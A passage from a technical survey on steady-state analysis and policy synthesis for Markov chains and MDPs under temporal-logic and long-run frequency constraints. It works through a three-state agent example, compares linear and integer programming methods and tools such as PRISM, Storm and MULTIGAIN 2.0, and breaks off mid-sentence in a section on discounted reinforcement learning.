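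The product for "always direct" satisfies this condition. From any pair $(s,q)$, the automaton has exactly one transition for each next state $s'$, so the total probability of moving to the block of $s'$ is $P(s,s')$, whatever $q$ is. Lumping the product therefore gives back the agent's original chain.

Velasquez and colleagues also give a test for whether the original chain is a unichain. The chain is a unichain if and only if some environment state appears in every recurrent class of the product. This works because removing the automaton states from a recurrent class of the product leaves a recurrent class of the original chain, and two recurrent classes of the same chain either coincide or share no states. In the example, home appears in both the "succeeded" and the "failed" class.

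When the test succeeds, any solution of the product's steady-state equations gives the correct sums, even if it divides the time wrongly between the classes. For example, a solution that gave the two classes equal weight would still give $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac58 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac58 = \tfrac58$ as the long-run fraction of time spent in home. A program therefore doesn't need to compute the probability of reaching each class.

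### Policies that use the automaton's state

The lumping argument assumes that the agent acts the same way in $(s,q)$ and $(s,q')$. However, the policies of Velasquez and colleagues select actions based on both the environment state and the automaton state, so the agent may act differently in the two pairs. The proof in the extended version of their paper sets both transition probabilities equal to that of the original chain, which is incorrect for some of the policies the paper allows.

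Take the formula G (danger → F tool), which requires the agent to find the tool again after every danger. A two-state automaton can check it. The automaton is "clear" at the start, switches to "owing" on danger and back to "clear" on the tool, and does not change at home. Suppose the agent goes direct when the automaton is clear and careful when it is owing. The product has four pairs:

| From | To | Long-run frequency |
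|---|---|---|
| (home, clear) | (home, clear) 0.4; (tool, clear) 0.5; (danger, owing) 0.1 | 10/22 |
| (home, owing) | (home, owing) 0.8; (tool, clear) 0.2 | 5/22 |
| (tool, clear) | (home, clear) 1 | 6/22 |
| (danger, owing) | (home, owing) 1 | 1/22 |

All four pairs form one recurrent class. The probability of moving to danger is 0.1 from (home, clear) and 0 from (home, owing), so the grouping is not lumpable. The sequence of environment states is not a Markov chain, because the probability of moving from home to danger depends on what happened before.

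The agent spends 68.2% of its time at home, 27.3% at the tool and 4.5% in danger, so it meets both frequency requirements. It still fails the requirement to reach the tool before danger, because it starts by going direct. A memoryless agent that goes direct with probability 2/3 on each visit home would have the same frequencies, because this agent spends two thirds of its time at home in the "clear" mode.

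The gap in the argument can lead to wrong results when the product has several recurrent classes. An example is the earlier agent that goes direct on its first trip, then stays direct if it found the tool and turns careful if it met danger. The automaton for ¬danger U tool provides all the memory this policy needs. Home and tool appear in both recurrent classes of the product, so the shared-state test succeeds, but the agent divides its time differently in the two classes.

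If $w$ is the weight of the "succeeded" class, the long-run frequency of danger is $w/16$ and that of the tool is $5w/16 + (1-w)/6$. The steady-state equations hold for any $w$ between 0 and 1. With $w = 0.7$, the frequencies are 4.4% for danger and 26.9% for the tool, so both requirements seem to hold. But the true weight is the probability of finding the tool first, which is 5/6. The frequency of danger is then 5.2%, so the policy fails the danger requirement.

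Checking a given policy only requires computing the probability of reaching each class of the product, multiplying it by the frequencies inside that class, and adding the results for all pairs $(s,q)$ with the same $s$. This method is correct whether or not the policy uses the automaton's state. A policy search that relies on the shared-state test alone needs an extra condition, such as requiring the same action in $(s,q)$ and $(s,q')$, which would exclude both of these policies.

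Velasquez and colleagues also overstate a smaller claim, that recurrent classes with a shared state are identical except for the order of their states. If we check ¬danger U tool and G (danger → F tool) together for "always direct", one class has four pairs because the automaton still distinguishes clear from owing, while the other has three because the automaton has already failed. The sums are still correct here because both classes lump to the same chain.

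### When a program stops too early

For a small chain, a program can solve the equations by elimination. Large chains often need the power method, which starts from some distribution and repeatedly multiplies it by $P$. PRISM used to stop once a multiplication barely changed the result, and Meggendorfer shows that this rule is as unsafe here as it is for reachability.

His counterexample has only four states, but two of its transitions have probabilities of around one in ten million. PRISM's explicit engine stopped immediately and gave no state a frequency above 1/3, although the chain spends 4/9 of its time in one state. PRISM's default engine found the right answer after about 100 million iterations, but on a slightly different chain it also stopped immediately with a wrong answer.

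Meggendorfer knows of no general test for how close the power method is to the true distribution. His alternative computes one state's frequency at a time and gives bounds on it. For danger under "always direct", the calculation amounts to finding the probability that the agent is in danger exactly $n$ steps from now, for each state it might be in at present:

| Steps ahead | From home | From tool | From danger |
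|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.0544 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The long-run frequency of danger is an average of the three numbers in any row, weighted by the long-run frequencies of home, tool and danger, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of them. The smallest number in the last row is 5.44%, so danger has a frequency of at least 5.44%. The policy therefore fails, and the program can stop.

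Within a single aperiodic recurrent class, the bounds always converge. Bounds on some states also limit the others, because all frequencies sum to 1. If the agent spends at least 99% of its time in one state, it spends at most 1% in all the others combined, and the program may not need to build them. Meggendorfer uses this to explore only the parts of a chain that matter. On a network protocol model with 251,740 states, his sampling method took 1 second, compared with 99 seconds for PRISM and 238 seconds for his own implementation of the classical equations. On another model with 56,128 states, where exploring only part of the chain helped less, his sampling method took 64 seconds and PRISM took 5.

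### Expected visiting times

Mertens, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains*, compute the whole distribution from the expected number of visits to each state. For a transient state $s$, this number $x(s)$ satisfies

$$x(s) = \text{init}(s) + \sum_{t\ \text{transient}} x(t)\,P(t,s),$$

where $\text{init}(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. A visit to $s$ is either the start of the run or an arrival from another visit.

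These numbers give the probability of reaching each recurrent class, for all classes at once. In the product for "always direct" and ¬danger U tool, the only transient pair is (home, waiting). The chain visits it $x$ times on average, where $x = 1 + 0.4x$, so $x = 5/3$. Each visit leads directly to the "succeeded" class with probability 0.5 and to the "failed" class with probability 0.1, so the overall probabilities of reaching them are $5/3 \cdot 0.5 = 5/6$ and $5/3 \cdot 0.1 = 1/6$. The classical method solves a separate system of equations for each class, which becomes slow when there are thousands of classes.

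The same idea works inside a recurrent class if we start the chain at any state and stop it at its first return to that state. Starting from home, the "always direct" agent makes on average one visit to home (the start), 0.5 visits to the tool and 0.1 visits to danger before it returns. Dividing by the total of 1.6 gives long-run frequencies of 5/8, 5/16 and 1/16.

To guarantee accuracy, Mertens and colleagues compute the visiting times with interval iteration, which bounds the answer from below and above. For probabilities, the iteration can start from an upper bound of 1, but visiting times can be arbitrarily large, so the program first has to calculate a valid upper bound.

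If every visiting time inside a class has a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$, the frequencies within that class have a relative error of at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The probabilities of reaching the classes are as accurate as the visiting times used to compute them. If the probability of reaching a class has a relative error of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and a frequency within that class has a relative error of at most $\varepsilon_2$, the product of the probability and the frequency has a relative error of at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$.

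With visiting times accurate to 0.1%, the final frequencies are accurate to about 0.3%. The computed frequency of danger under "always direct" would then lie between 6.23% and 6.27%, which is precise enough to show that the policy exceeds its 5% limit.

### Benchmark results

Mertens and colleagues added their methods to Storm and tested them on 79 chains, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. Every method in Storm except the classical method with exact arithmetic was faster than PRISM and Meggendorfer's program, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

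The fastest combination used visiting times only for the probabilities of reaching each class and solved the equations with an iterative method that gives no guarantee. Interval iteration was slower than elimination, but elimination in ordinary arithmetic has rounding errors that the program does not track. Rounding can also affect interval iteration, because the program did not yet round its bounds outwards.

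None of the stationary distributions that could be compared with an exact answer was wrong. In a separate test of visiting times on 62 chains, where any relative error above 0.1% counted as wrong, ordinary value iteration gave 7 wrong results, the fast iterative method gave 2, and interval iteration gave none.

The largest example was the Fast Dice Roller, an algorithm that simulates a fair die with any number of sides by tossing coins. Every outcome is its own recurrent class, so the classical method needs one system of equations per side. The new method verified a die with 32,000 sides, whose chain has 4.8 million states, within the time limit. Exact arithmetic took about as long as interval iteration here, so the program could confirm that all sides have exactly the same probability.

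### Storm and PRISM today

Storm did not directly support stationary distributions when Meggendorfer ran his comparison in 2023. The visiting-time methods are now part of its main release, and Storm (2025) lists further improvements to steady-state computations in version 1.10.0. Users who need a guaranteed error bound have to select interval iteration or exact arithmetic.

In PRISM, the query `S=? [ "danger" ]` returns the long-run frequency of danger. The manual page *The S Operator* defines the result separately for each starting state, so evaluating the query in a state inside a recurrent class gives the frequency for runs that end up in that class. The current version, 4.11, came out in October 2026. According to PRISM's *Download* page, it finds strongly connected components faster, a step that any calculation with several recurrent classes needs.

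PRISM can also compute the frequencies of all states at once with the option `-ss`, and adding `-exportss` writes them to a file. In a multichain, the user has to check the initial distribution. PRISM's manual page *Computing Steady-state And Transient Probabilities* explains that PRISM gives all initial states equal probability unless the user supplies other values. If someone modeled the agent with the one-time coin toss using two initial states, one for direct and one for careful, PRISM would by default replace the probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 with 1/2 each. The reported time at the tool would drop from 27.6% to 24.0%, and a policy that meets the 25% requirement on average would seem to fail it.

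## Finding a policy that meets temporal and long-run requirements together

The three-state agent still has no policy that meets all of its requirements: reach the tool before danger with probability at least 0.9, spend at least 25% of its time at the tool, and spend at most 5% in danger.

This agent has a single choice in a single state, so we can search by hand. If a memoryless policy goes direct with probability $p$ whenever it is at home, then

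$$\Pr(\text{tool first}) = \frac{0.2+0.3p}{0.2+0.4p}, \qquad \pi(\text{tool}) = \frac{0.2+0.3p}{1.2+0.4p}, \qquad \pi(\text{danger}) = \frac{0.1p}{1.2+0.4p}.$$

Reaching the tool first with probability 0.9 requires $p \le 1/3$, but spending 25% of the time there requires $p \ge 1/2$, so no memoryless policy can do both. If the tool must come first with probability 1, the gap is wider because $p$ must be 0.

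A policy with memory avoids the conflict, because the order of tool and danger matters only until the first visit to the tool, while the long-run frequencies depend only on what the agent does afterwards. An agent following "careful until the tool, then direct" therefore reaches the tool before danger with probability 1 and spends 31.25% of its time there in the long run.

No deterministic policy that depends only on the environment state and the state of the automaton for ¬danger U tool meets all the requirements. Once the agent has found the tool, such a policy makes the same choice every time the agent is at home. Always going direct puts the agent in danger 6.25% of the time, above the 5% limit, and always going careful gives it too little time at the tool. A randomised policy meets all the requirements if the agent is careful until it finds the tool and then goes direct with any probability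 between 0.5 and 0.75. With probability 0.6, for example, the agent spends 26.4% of its time at the tool and 4.2% in danger.

The agent can use extra memory instead of a coin flip to choose between direct and careful. If, after finding the tool, it alternates between the two on successive steps from home, it spends exactly 25% of its time at the tool and 3.6% in danger. This takes one more bit of memory than the automaton provides.

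### End components

In a larger MDP, a program has to do the search, and it starts by finding the end components, where a run can settle. An end component is a set of states together with some of their actions. None of these actions can lead out of the set, and the agent can get from any state in the set to any other using only these actions. The agent can therefore stay inside forever and visit every state again and again.

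The three-state MDP has three end components. One consists of home and tool with the actions careful and return. The other two contain all three states, one with the actions direct and return and the other with every action. The component with every action is a maximal end component, because no larger end component contains it. A program can find all maximal end components in polynomial time.

Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often on a run form an end component with probability 1, so end components play the same role in MDPs as recurrent classes in Markov chains. In the product with a Büchi automaton, a maximal end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state. The product for ¬danger U tool has two maximal end components, one made up of the "succeeded" pairs and the other of the "failed" pairs, and only the "succeeded" one is accepting. The pair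 (home, waiting) belongs to neither, because each action leaves it for good with probability at least 0.2.

Rabin automata require an extra step because a maximal end component may contain forbidden states that the agent could avoid. For example, the whole three-state MDP is one maximal end component and contains danger, but "always careful" still satisfies the formula F G ¬danger ("eventually never danger again"). To find this policy, a program must first delete danger and every action that can lead there, then look for end components in what remains. Velasquez and colleagues define accepting components without this deletion, so their definition does not cover such cases.

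Ordinary LTL synthesis maximises the probability of reaching an accepting end component. Once inside, the agent only has to keep using all of the component's actions, and how often it uses each one doesn't affect whether the formula holds. In the "succeeded" component, the agent can spend from 1/6 to 5/16 of its time at the tool and from 0 to 1/16 in danger, and ¬danger U tool holds in every case.

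Steady-state constraints depend on these choices and can also change which component the agent should enter. Bals and colleagues give an MDP with three maximal end components, all of which satisfy the formula. The middle one has the highest reward, but a requirement to spend 60% of the time in green states forces the agent into the one on the right.

### Steady-state control before temporal formulas

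The first results on this problem concerned only long-run frequencies. Akshay, Bertrand and colleagues (2013), in *The steady-state control problem for Markov decision processes*, asked whether some policy gives every state a prescribed frequency. They proved that if any policy achieves these frequencies, a memoryless randomised policy does too, provided that every deterministic memoryless policy makes all states recurrent and produces an aperiodic chain.

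If the target fixes the long-run frequency of every state, finding this policy means solving linear equations. Suppose the three-state agent should spend 2/3 of its time at home, 17/60 at the tool and 1/20 in danger. The balance equation for danger is $\tfrac23 \cdot p \cdot 0.1 = \tfrac1{20}$, so $p = 0.75$. The problem is harder if the target fixes only the total frequency for each label, which may cover many states. The frequency $h$ of each state is then also unknown, so the equations contain products such as $h \cdot p$. For this case, Akshay and colleagues gave an algorithm that uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time. They also proved that if the agent cannot fully observe its state, no algorithm can solve the problem in general.

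The three-state MDP violates their assumption, because "always careful" makes danger transient.

In 2019, Velasquez, in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control*, removed the products by treating each one as a single unknown. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the share of all steps in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These numbers are called occupation measures. The frequency of a state is the sum of its occupation measures, and the policy follows by division:

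$$\pi(s) = \sum_a x_{s,a}, \qquad \sigma(a \mid s) = \frac{x_{s,a}}{\sum_b x_{s,b}}.$$

The balance equations, the frequency bounds and the average reward are all linear in $x$, so a linear program can find the best policy in polynomial time. On random MDPs with 10,000 states, the faster of two solvers took about nine minutes.

Velasquez dropped the assumption about all policies but required the chosen policy to make every state recurrent. Extra constraints enforce this with two imaginary flows that start from the same state. One follows the transitions that the policy uses, and the other follows them in reverse. Every other state must absorb some of both flows, which ensures that the policy can reach it from the state where the flows start and can return from it to that state.

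If the three-state agent only has to meet its two limits on time, the program can find a suitable $p$ between 0.5 and 0.75. But it cannot handle the product with ¬danger U tool, because (home, waiting) is transient under every policy.

Atia and colleagues allowed transient states and several recurrent classes. They began with a problem in Kallenberg's 1983 linear program. In a multichain, dividing the occupation measures gives the right action probabilities within each recurrent class but loses the weights of the classes, so the policy may reach the classes in different proportions from those in the solution. In their example, the solution assigned 50% of all steps to one action, but the resulting policy used it for only about 42%.

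To solve this, they restricted the policies to edge-preserving ones. Such a policy gives every action a positive probability in each part of the MDP that no policy can leave, and it must reach all of these parts. This makes the probabilities of reaching them easier to encode, but it is too restrictive for many temporal formulas. In the product for ¬danger U tool, the "succeeded" pairs form one part that no policy can leave, and the "failed" pairs form another. An edge-preserving policy has to reach both, so it cannot satisfy the formula with probability 1. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia and Beckus, 2020) extended the approach to general multichain MDPs with further linear programs, again with memoryless policies.

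In 2021, Velasquez and colleagues and Křetínský introduced two ways of adding temporal formulas. Velasquez and colleagues used an integer program to search for deterministic policies on the product, and developed this method further until 2024. Křetínský allowed every kind of policy, including randomised ones with unlimited memory, and needed only a linear program.

### Křetínský's linear program

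Křetínský divides a run into a transient phase, in which the agent moves to an end component, and a recurrent phase, in which it stays there and follows its long-run behaviour. The program works on the product of the MDP and the automaton. Křetínský uses limit-deterministic automata, whose jump becomes an extra choice for the policy, but the deterministic automaton for ¬danger U tool works the same way.

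For each product pair $v$ and action $a$, the program has three kinds of unknown, none of which may be negative:

- $y_{v,a}$ is the expected number of times the agent takes $a$ in $v$ during the transient phase.
- $z_v$ is the probability that the agent switches to the recurrent phase in $v$.
- $x_{v,a}$ is the long-run frequency of taking $a$ in $v$.

Suppose the three-state agent must reach the tool before danger with probability 1, meet both limits on time and, within those limits, spend as much time as possible at the tool.

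**Transient flow.** For every pair $v$,

$$\text{init}(v) + \sum_{u,a} y_{u,a}\, P_\otimes(u,a,v) = \sum_a y_{v,a} + z_v,$$

where $\text{init}(v)$ is 1 for the initial pair and 0 for all others. The left side counts the expected arrivals in $v$. After each arrival, the agent either takes another transient action or switches. If the agent always goes careful in (home, waiting), the equation is $1 + 0.8y = y$, so $y = 5$. This is the average number of attempts it needs to find the tool.

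**Switching.** The switching probabilities within maximal end components must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{v \text{ in a maximal end component}} z_v = 1.$$

This prevents the agent from staying in the transient phase forever. In the example, the agent can switch as soon as it reaches (tool, succeeded), so $z = 1$ there.

**Matching the phases.** For every maximal end component $C$,

$$\sum_{v \in C} z_v = \sum_{(v,a) \in C} x_{v,a}.$$

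The share of time spent in a component equals the probability of settling there. The ordinary steady-state equations lack this condition, so they do not determine the weights of the recurrent classes. If the agent went direct while waiting, it would enter the "failed" component with probability 1/6, and the program would have to assign 1/6 of the long-run time to that component.

**Recurrent flow.** For every pair $v$,

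$$\sum_{u,a} x_{u,a}\, P_\otimes(u,a,v) = \sum_a x_{v,a}.$$

These are the steady-state equations in terms of occupation measures. For (tool, succeeded), the equation is $0.5\,x_{\text{direct}} + 0.2\,x_{\text{careful}} = x_{\text{tool}}$.

**The temporal formula.** If the formula must hold with probability at least $\theta$, the time spent outside accepting components is limited:

$$\sum_{(v,a) \text{ outside accepting components}} x_{v,a} \le 1 - \theta.$$

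The matching condition makes time shares equal to probabilities, so time shares can replace probabilities here. With $\theta = 1$, the agent is not allowed to enter the "failed" component. With $\theta = 0.9$, it could go direct with probability up to 1/3 while waiting. It would then leave home after three steps on average instead of five, but its best possible long-run frequencies would stay the same.

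**Frequencies.** For every steady-state constraint with label $p$ and bounds $l$ and $u$,

$$l \le \sum_{v \text{ with label } p}\ \sum_a x_{v,a} \le u.$$

In the example, $x_{\text{tool}} \ge 0.25$ and $x_{\text{danger}} \le 0.05$.

If taking action $a$ in $v$ earns the reward $r(v,a)$, then the long-run average reward is $\sum x_{v,a}\, r(v,a)$. The program can maximise this average or constrain it to be at least a given threshold. Here, each step at the tool earns a reward of 1.

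The optimal solution is:

| Pair | Action | Long-run frequency |
|---|---|---|
| (home, succeeded) | direct | 1/2 |
| (home, succeeded) | careful | 1/6 |
| (tool, succeeded) | return | 17/60 |
| (danger, succeeded) | return | 1/20 |

Dividing the two home entries by their sum gives a policy in which the agent takes the careful action until it reaches the tool, then the direct action with probability 3/4. The agent spends 28.3% of its time at the tool and exactly 5% in danger.

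Křetínský proves that every policy meeting the requirements corresponds to a solution of the program, and that every solution yields such a policy. If the program has no solution, no policy meets the requirements, however much memory or randomness it uses. For example, no policy can keep danger at 5% or less and spend 30% of its time at the tool, since the maximum is 28.3%.

The program's size is polynomial in the sizes of the MDP and the automaton, and additional frequency bounds add no unknowns.

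### The integer program

Randomised policies are harder to test and explain than deterministic ones, and some users will not accept an agent that randomises its choices. Velasquez and colleagues therefore look for a policy that always takes the same action in the same product pair. They also require the agent's chain to be a unichain. The sixteen constraints in their program fall into five groups.

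1. **Long-run balance.** The occupation measures satisfy the steady-state equations on the product and add up to 1.
2. **One action per pair.** A variable for each pair and action is 1 if the policy takes the action and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of these variables is 1 in each pair, and actions that the policy does not take have frequency 0.
3. **Reachability.** An imaginary flow starts at the initial pair and follows only the chosen actions. Pairs that receive no flow must have frequency 0. Without this group, the program could meet a constraint by assigning time to a recurrent class that the agent never reaches.
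4. **The requirements.** The frequencies of the labels lie within their bounds, and accepting states have a positive total frequency.
5. **A shared state.** Some environment state appears in every accepting component that the policy uses, which is meant to guarantee a unichain.

A linear program cannot require a policy to choose a single action for each pair. The average of any two solutions to a set of linear constraints also satisfies those constraints, but the average of "always direct" and "always careful" takes each action half the time. The third and fifth groups also need whole-number variables, because they record yes-or-no facts such as whether a pair is reachable.

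Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Velasquez showed in 2019 that finding a deterministic policy that meets long-run requirements is NP-hard even without a temporal formula. For example, an agent might have to spend $1/n$ of its time in each of $n$ cities in a network where every action leads to a neighbouring city with certainty. A deterministic policy that visits every city can meet this requirement only by repeating a round trip that passes through each city once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

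The constraints that Velasquez and colleagues published in 2021 guarantee only that the formula holds with positive probability, because they only require accepting states to have a positive frequency. For example, with the formula ¬danger U tool and a minimum of 25% at the tool, the program accepts the policy "always direct", which satisfies the formula with probability 5/6. Their own grid example has the same weakness, since they describe its policy as having a "non-zero probability of being trapped in the accepting" class.

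With the 5% limit on danger added, no deterministic policy on this product meets the requirements. The program still accepts the agent whose first trip decides whether it stays direct or turns careful. The shared-state test does not fix the weights of this agent's two recurrent classes, so the program can understate the agent's time in danger. Building the policy's product chain and checking it separately reveals both errors and takes little time compared with the search.

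A deterministic policy can meet all the requirements on a larger product that also includes the automaton for G (danger → F tool). Under this policy, the agent is careful until it first finds the tool, and afterwards goes direct except between a danger and the next visit to the tool. Every policy considered here already satisfies the added formula with probability 1, so adding its automaton only provides memory.

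### How much memory a policy needs

Křetínský gives two small examples in which memory is essential. In the first, the agent starts in state $s$, where it can stay or move to state $t$, which it can never leave. It must spend half its time in each state, on average over many runs. Under a memoryless policy that gives moving any positive probability, the agent eventually moves to $t$ and stays there forever. If the probability is zero, it stays in $s$ forever. A policy with two memory modes can meet the requirement by tossing a fair coin on the first step to decide whether the agent stays or moves, then sticking with the result.

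The example refutes a claim in Velasquez's 2019 paper that memoryless policies always suffice. Akshay and colleagues had used the same MDP to show why their proof needs its assumption. If the agent moves with probability $1/(n+1)$ at each step, it spends all its long-run time in $t$ for every $n$. In the limit the probability is 0, and the agent spends all its time in $s$. The long-run share of time in $t$ therefore jumps from 1 to 0 and is never one half.

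Křetínský's other example is the basis for the agent that waited at home ever longer between visits to the tool. In this example, the agent can return from $t$ to $s$, and it must visit $t$ infinitely often but spend 100% of its long-run time in $s$. Only a policy with unbounded memory can meet both requirements, for example by moving to $t$ with probability $1/n$ at step $n$.

The remedy is to let the frequencies miss their bounds by a small tolerance $\delta$. A memoryless policy that moves to $t$ with probability $\delta$ spends $\delta/(1+\delta)$ of its time there, which is less than $\delta$. (The paper gives the probability as $1/\delta$, which is a misprint, since this exceeds 1 for every $\delta$ below 1.)

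The same idea works for every solution of the linear program. Let $x$ be the solution's frequencies, and let $\hat{x}$ be another set of frequencies that satisfies the recurrent flow equations, gives each component the same total time and uses every action in the components that $x$ uses. Then

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,\hat{x}$$

also satisfies the equations. Each component that the agent enters now forms a single recurrent class, so dividing the entries of $x'$ gives a memoryless policy with exactly these frequencies. They differ from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The complete policy needs only two modes on the product, one for each phase.

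Křetínský also suggests a constraint that stops visits to accepting states from becoming ever rarer. It requires the total frequency of these visits to be at least $1/f$, so the agent visits an accepting state at least once every $f$ steps on average.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, subject to visiting another set infinitely often with at least a given probability. At a junction with a road to each set, where both roads lead back, a deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same road, so it visits only one of the sets. A policy that alternates between the roads visits both infinitely often with probability 1. Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever the constraint can be met, some optimal policy picks one of two randomised memoryless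 policies at the start and follows it for the whole run. The two policies can instead be deterministic if each has one bit of memory to record which set it visited last.

### Recurrent cycles that never meet

Křetínský's constraints apply to averages over runs, so individual runs can violate them even when all runs end in the same end component. This happens in the watering-can example of Bals and colleagues, where the agent must spend at least 25% of its time at home and put out fires as often as possible. Their program MULTIGAIN 2.0, which implements Křetínský's method, found a maximum average reward of 0.5. The long-run part of its policy consists of two separate cycles, one through home and one through the burning cells.

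The agent cannot stand still, so it can be at home for at most half the steps of a cycle. If half the runs end in the home cycle and half in the fire cycle, the agent spends an average of 25% of its steps at home and earns an average reward of 0.5. But once a run settles into one of these cycles, the agent either never goes home again or never puts out another fire.

The two cycles belong to the same end component, so the agent could also move between them. If it stays in each for a long time before switching to the other, every run has nearly the required frequencies. Mixing in a small amount of every action, as in the formula for $x'$, connects the cycles in a similar way.

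The problem does not arise for the three-state agent, because every cycle passes through home. A policy that tosses a coin once to choose between direct (probability 3/4) and careful (1/4) meets the limits only on average. But dividing its occupation measures gives a policy that tosses a new coin at each step from home and goes direct with probability 9/13. This second policy has the same occupation measures and meets the limits on every run with probability 1.

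### MULTIGAIN 2.0

MULTIGAIN 2.0 extends PRISM and accepts several kinds of query, each with its own keyword:

- `multi` allows every policy, including randomised policies with unlimited memory.
- `mlessmulti` takes a number $N$, requires a visit to an accepting state at least every $N$ steps on average and returns the smallest tolerance $\delta$ for which a policy exists. In Křetínský's example with the return from $t$, $N = 1000$ gives $\delta = 0.001$.
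- `detmulti` looks for a deterministic policy with an integer program based on that of Velasquez and colleagues.
- `unichain` examines each accepting component separately and returns a policy that settles in only one of them.

The query for the three-state agent is

`multi(R{"finds"}max=? [ S ], P>=1 [ !"danger" U "tool" ], S>=0.25 [ "tool" ], S<=0.05 [ "danger" ])`

and its exact answer is 17/60. If a query maximises several rewards, the program approximates the Pareto curve, which shows how much of one reward the agent must give up to gain more of another.

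Both groups tested their programs on random grids with four labels. The table gives the range of average run times over the formulas tested.

| Program | Grid | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program, with reward | 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.3 to 2.3 seconds |
| Integer program, with reward | 16 × 16 | 256 | 1.4 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| MULTIGAIN 2.0, no reward | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 2.5 to 26 seconds |
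| MULTIGAIN 2.0, with reward | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 1.8 to 14.7 minutes |

The state counts are for the grid alone, and the product with the automaton can be several times larger. Velasquez and colleagues used the faster computer, with eight times as much memory, so hardware does not explain the linear program's advantage. But the problems also had different formulas and frequency bounds. The integer program had to find deterministic policies, while the tests of MULTIGAIN 2.0 allowed randomised ones and required the formula to hold with probability only 0.5.

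Run times varied widely even among grids of the same size. For one formula on 8 × 8 grids, the integer program took 13 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 84 seconds, so a few grids must have taken far longer than the rest.

Adding frequency bounds (steady-state constraints) slowed MULTIGAIN 2.0 relatively little. On 64 × 64 grids, going from 10 to 500 bounds raised the average solving time from about 6 to 27 seconds for the hardest of three formulas, and from about 1 to 2.3 seconds for the easiest. Solving time also depended on the solver. Without a reward, the commercial solver Gurobi took 2 seconds on the hardest formula and the free solver lp_solve took 15. With a reward, however, lp_solve was more than twice as fast as Gurobi on the easiest formula.

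### Patterns, speed and simple policies

Some long-run requirements concern patterns of states rather than single states. Huang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Control Synthesis against LTL Specifications with Long-Run Visit Proportion Objectives*, describe a robot that must gather data, upload it and recharge, and should preferably gather straight after recharging. They compare two repeating eleven-step routes with identical state frequencies. Both routes therefore satisfy the same steady-state constraints on individual states, even though the pattern "recharge, transit, gather" covers 3/11 of the steps on one route and 6/11 on the other.

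Their method searches for a route on which the pattern's share is close to a chosen value, but it assumes that every action has only one possible outcome. For an MDP, one could add an automaton that tracks the last few labels. Completing the pattern then becomes an event in the product, and a linear program can limit how often it occurs.

Policies can also differ in how quickly they approach their long-run frequencies. *Fast Mixing Steady-State Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for a policy that reaches a given target distribution as fast as possible, assuming the MDP is ergodic. Finding the fastest policy is generally a hard non-convex problem, so the paper solves a convex approximation.

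The three-state agent illustrates the trade-off. After the agent finds the tool, the gap between its probability of being at home and the long-run value of that probability is multiplied by $0.2 + 0.4p$ at each step. This factor is 0.4 for the policy that only just meets the 25% requirement ($p = 0.5$) and 0.5 for the policy that spends the most time at the tool ($p = 0.75$), so the second policy settles more slowly.

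A policy from any of these programs is a table with an entry for every product pair, which may be too large for a person to read. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, search for policies with a prescribed structure, such as a small decision tree. In their running example, a beetle crossing a tiled floor must move in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour, and in different directions on blue and yellow tiles.

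A single integer program can encode such rules, but solving it is usually slow. Heck and colleagues divide the work between a logic solver and Storm. The solver fixes some of the choices, for example north on yellow, south on red and west on blue. Storm then computes the best result any policy can achieve with those choices fixed and all others free. If even this result is too low, the solver can reject every policy that makes those three choices. The search either finds a suitable policy or proves that none exists.

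The method can also require one policy to work in several environments, such as the same floor with different starting tiles. In the paper's experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than a single combined program. However, it measures a policy by expected total reward and does not handle steady-state constraints, so it cannot yet find a small decision tree that keeps an agent's time in danger below 5%.

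## Training and checking when the transition probabilities are unknown

Every calculation so far has needed the transition probabilities. These are often unknown, and the only way to learn about the environment is to act in it and observe the results. An agent can still train on the product of the environment and an automaton, because updating the automaton's state requires a label but no transition probabilities.

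### Training with an automaton beside the environment

One training step goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the current pair of environment state and automaton state and picks an action.
2. The environment moves to a new state. A small program passes the labels of that state to the automaton, which moves too.
3. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the automaton's step is accepting and 0 otherwise.
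4. The learning algorithm uses the reward and the new pair to update its estimate of the action's value.

For ¬danger U tool ("no danger before the tool"), the agent can therefore learn to be careful in (home, waiting) and to take the direct route in (home, succeeded). The program never builds the whole product, since it only has to track the current pair of environment and automaton states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of construction a sampling-based reduction. Anyone who can sample steps of the original environment can also sample steps of the new one.

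The reward must also depend on the automaton's memory. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then stays home forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves home, because one trip does not change the average. Any such reward that makes the first policy optimal also makes the second one optimal. A reward machine, an automaton that also determines the reward, solves this by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

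### Discount factors that favour the wrong policy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Earlier success is therefore worth more, even though the agent satisfies ¬danger U tool whether it finds the tool after one step or a thousand, if it avoids danger until then.

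Suppose the agent earns 1 when the automaton enters "succeeded". The expected discounted rewards from (home, waiting) are

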